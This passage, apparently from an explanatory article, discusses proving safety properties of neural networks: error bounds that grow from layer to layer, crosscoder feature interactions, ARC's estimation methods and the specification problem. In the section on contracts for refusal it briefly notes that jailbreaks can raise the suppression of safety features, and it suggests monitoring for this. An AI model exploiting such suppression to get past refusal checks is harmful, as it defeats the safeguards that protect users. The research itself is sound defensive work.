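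The last two rows describe the same models and simplification, and differ only in how the proof bounds the part that the explanation leaves out. Small omitted parts caused the same trouble elsewhere. One part of the model multiplies four matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the four errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in a real network.

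*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the approach to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. A crosscoder resembles an SAE but describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. The error in its description can grow from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error)

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double the error and add 0.01, the upper limit on the error would be about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty, even if the actual error stayed small.

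Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. This part is the difference between a layer's effect on all the active features together and the sum of its effects on each one alone. The proof therefore relies on calculating this difference instead of assuming the composition premise. For the story-writing model, the calculation gives useful limits within a single layer of one type but none for the model as a whole.

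The paper also reports that training can reduce these interactions. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 percent of its performance, while one trained to avoid interactions retained 63 percent. Stronger training against interactions made the crosscoder's description of the model less accurate. Even so, an auditor might do better to build dictionaries with weak interactions than to look for limits on strong ones afterwards.

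### Estimates instead of limits

Worst-case limits can be far above what actually happens, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on estimates instead. An estimate can reflect that many small errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't rule out an exception.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. To estimate a network's average output, its method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and works out how each layer changes that description, without running the network on any inputs. With 256 neurons per layer and the same computing budget, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller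 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error of less than 30 percent. A tester who drew that many samples would almost certainly not see such an event. An auditor would want this kind of estimate for a rare harmful combination.

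But the method's accuracy is guaranteed only on average over networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the text people send to language models. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of tiny trained networks. The largest one that the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

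According to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an algorithm that can use an explanation of a network to make estimates, whether or not a person could follow the explanation. ARC's longer-term plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This could make a model much safer, but it would not certify that a harmful combination never occurs.

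### What is missing for a language model

A proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen. For an image classifier, the statement can be that no wrong label scores as high as the right one. Nobody has a formula for a harmful answer, and researchers call this the specification problem. A warning not to mix bleach and ammonia contains much of the same information as advice to mix them, and whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and what they do next. ARC's plan also requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, though the function can be too slow for practical use.

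A developer could use a second AI model to score answers for harm and try to prove that the score always stays low. But the proof would apply only to the scores, so a harmful answer that the second model wrongly scored low would still pass.

Some narrower harms are easier to specify. Suppose an AI agent can delete files only through an ordinary program that checks for the owner's permission. A developer could prove that the program never deletes a file without permission, whatever input the model sends it. The proof doesn't require knowing anything about the model's features, but it covers only deletions that go through the program.

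If safety depends on the model's behaviour, the developer can split the proof in two. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to prove that a neural network meets a specification and, separately, that the surrounding system is safe with any component that meets that specification.

Contracts between features would be harder to write than contracts between functions. The function that chooses a bucket returns a single number, but a feature adds to an activation vector that many later components read. Its effect may depend on any other active feature, and sometimes on inactive backups.

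Such a contract might work as follows for refusal. Suppose that some features detect harmful requests and are guaranteed to produce a signal of at least 5 for every harmful request in the stated range. Other features are guaranteed to make the model refuse if the signal is at least 5 and suppression from other features is no more than 3. Together, these guarantees prove that the model will refuse those requests only if someone also proves that suppression never exceeds 3. Swain and Dutta found that jailbreaks can increase the suppression of safety features, which can break this kind of assumption.

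Such a contract could be useful even without proof of the missing assumption. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* suggests using contracts to guide tests and to monitor components that are too large to analyse in advance. A developer could search for prompts that push suppression above 3, and stop the model whenever suppression passed 3 in use. The monitor would help only if the rest of the contract were true.

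The proof would also need a limit on everything the features leave out. An auditor who ablates features can leave this remainder as it is on each prompt, but a proof has to allow for every value the remainder could take. Ladner and Althoff provide such limits for separate layers of small models over narrow ranges of inputs. A limit for a whole model would also have to keep the errors from building up from layer to layer.

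### Whether cheap proofs would close the gaps

AI systems have made proofs and verification software much easier to produce. Two researchers had Claude Code write vibecheck, the second-placed tool in the 2026 competition, over two months. Ladner and Althoff used AI to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An optimist could reasonably argue that language models will be verifiable once proofs take almost no effort to write.

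If AI could write proofs with little human effort, that would remove one obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the key bottleneck in earlier work. AI could also propose thousands of possible contracts and test which ones fit together. If there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up, AI might find a long proof, which a computer could check even if no person could read it.

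However, while Gross and colleagues wrote each argument once for all models of the same design, nearly all of a proof's length came from calculations on a particular model's weights. Trying all inputs of four numbers took 141 trillion operations, and adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and takes much longer inputs. Better explanations can greatly reduce the calculation, as they did for the small models, but so far the resulting guarantees have been weaker.

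No prover can prove a false statement either. If a jailbreak exists in the stated range, the model isn't safe in that range, and the developer would have to change the model until the statement became true. AI could help with this too, by finding counterexamples and retraining the model, but the hard part would then be building a safer model.

Making proofs easier to produce helps least with the specification problem. A proof checker can confirm that a model satisfies a formula, but not that the formula describes what people mean by harm. For example, a proof that a model never recommends mixing "bleach" with "ammonia" would not cover an answer that used other names for the same chemicals. AI could draft better formulas, but people would still have to decide whether to accept them.
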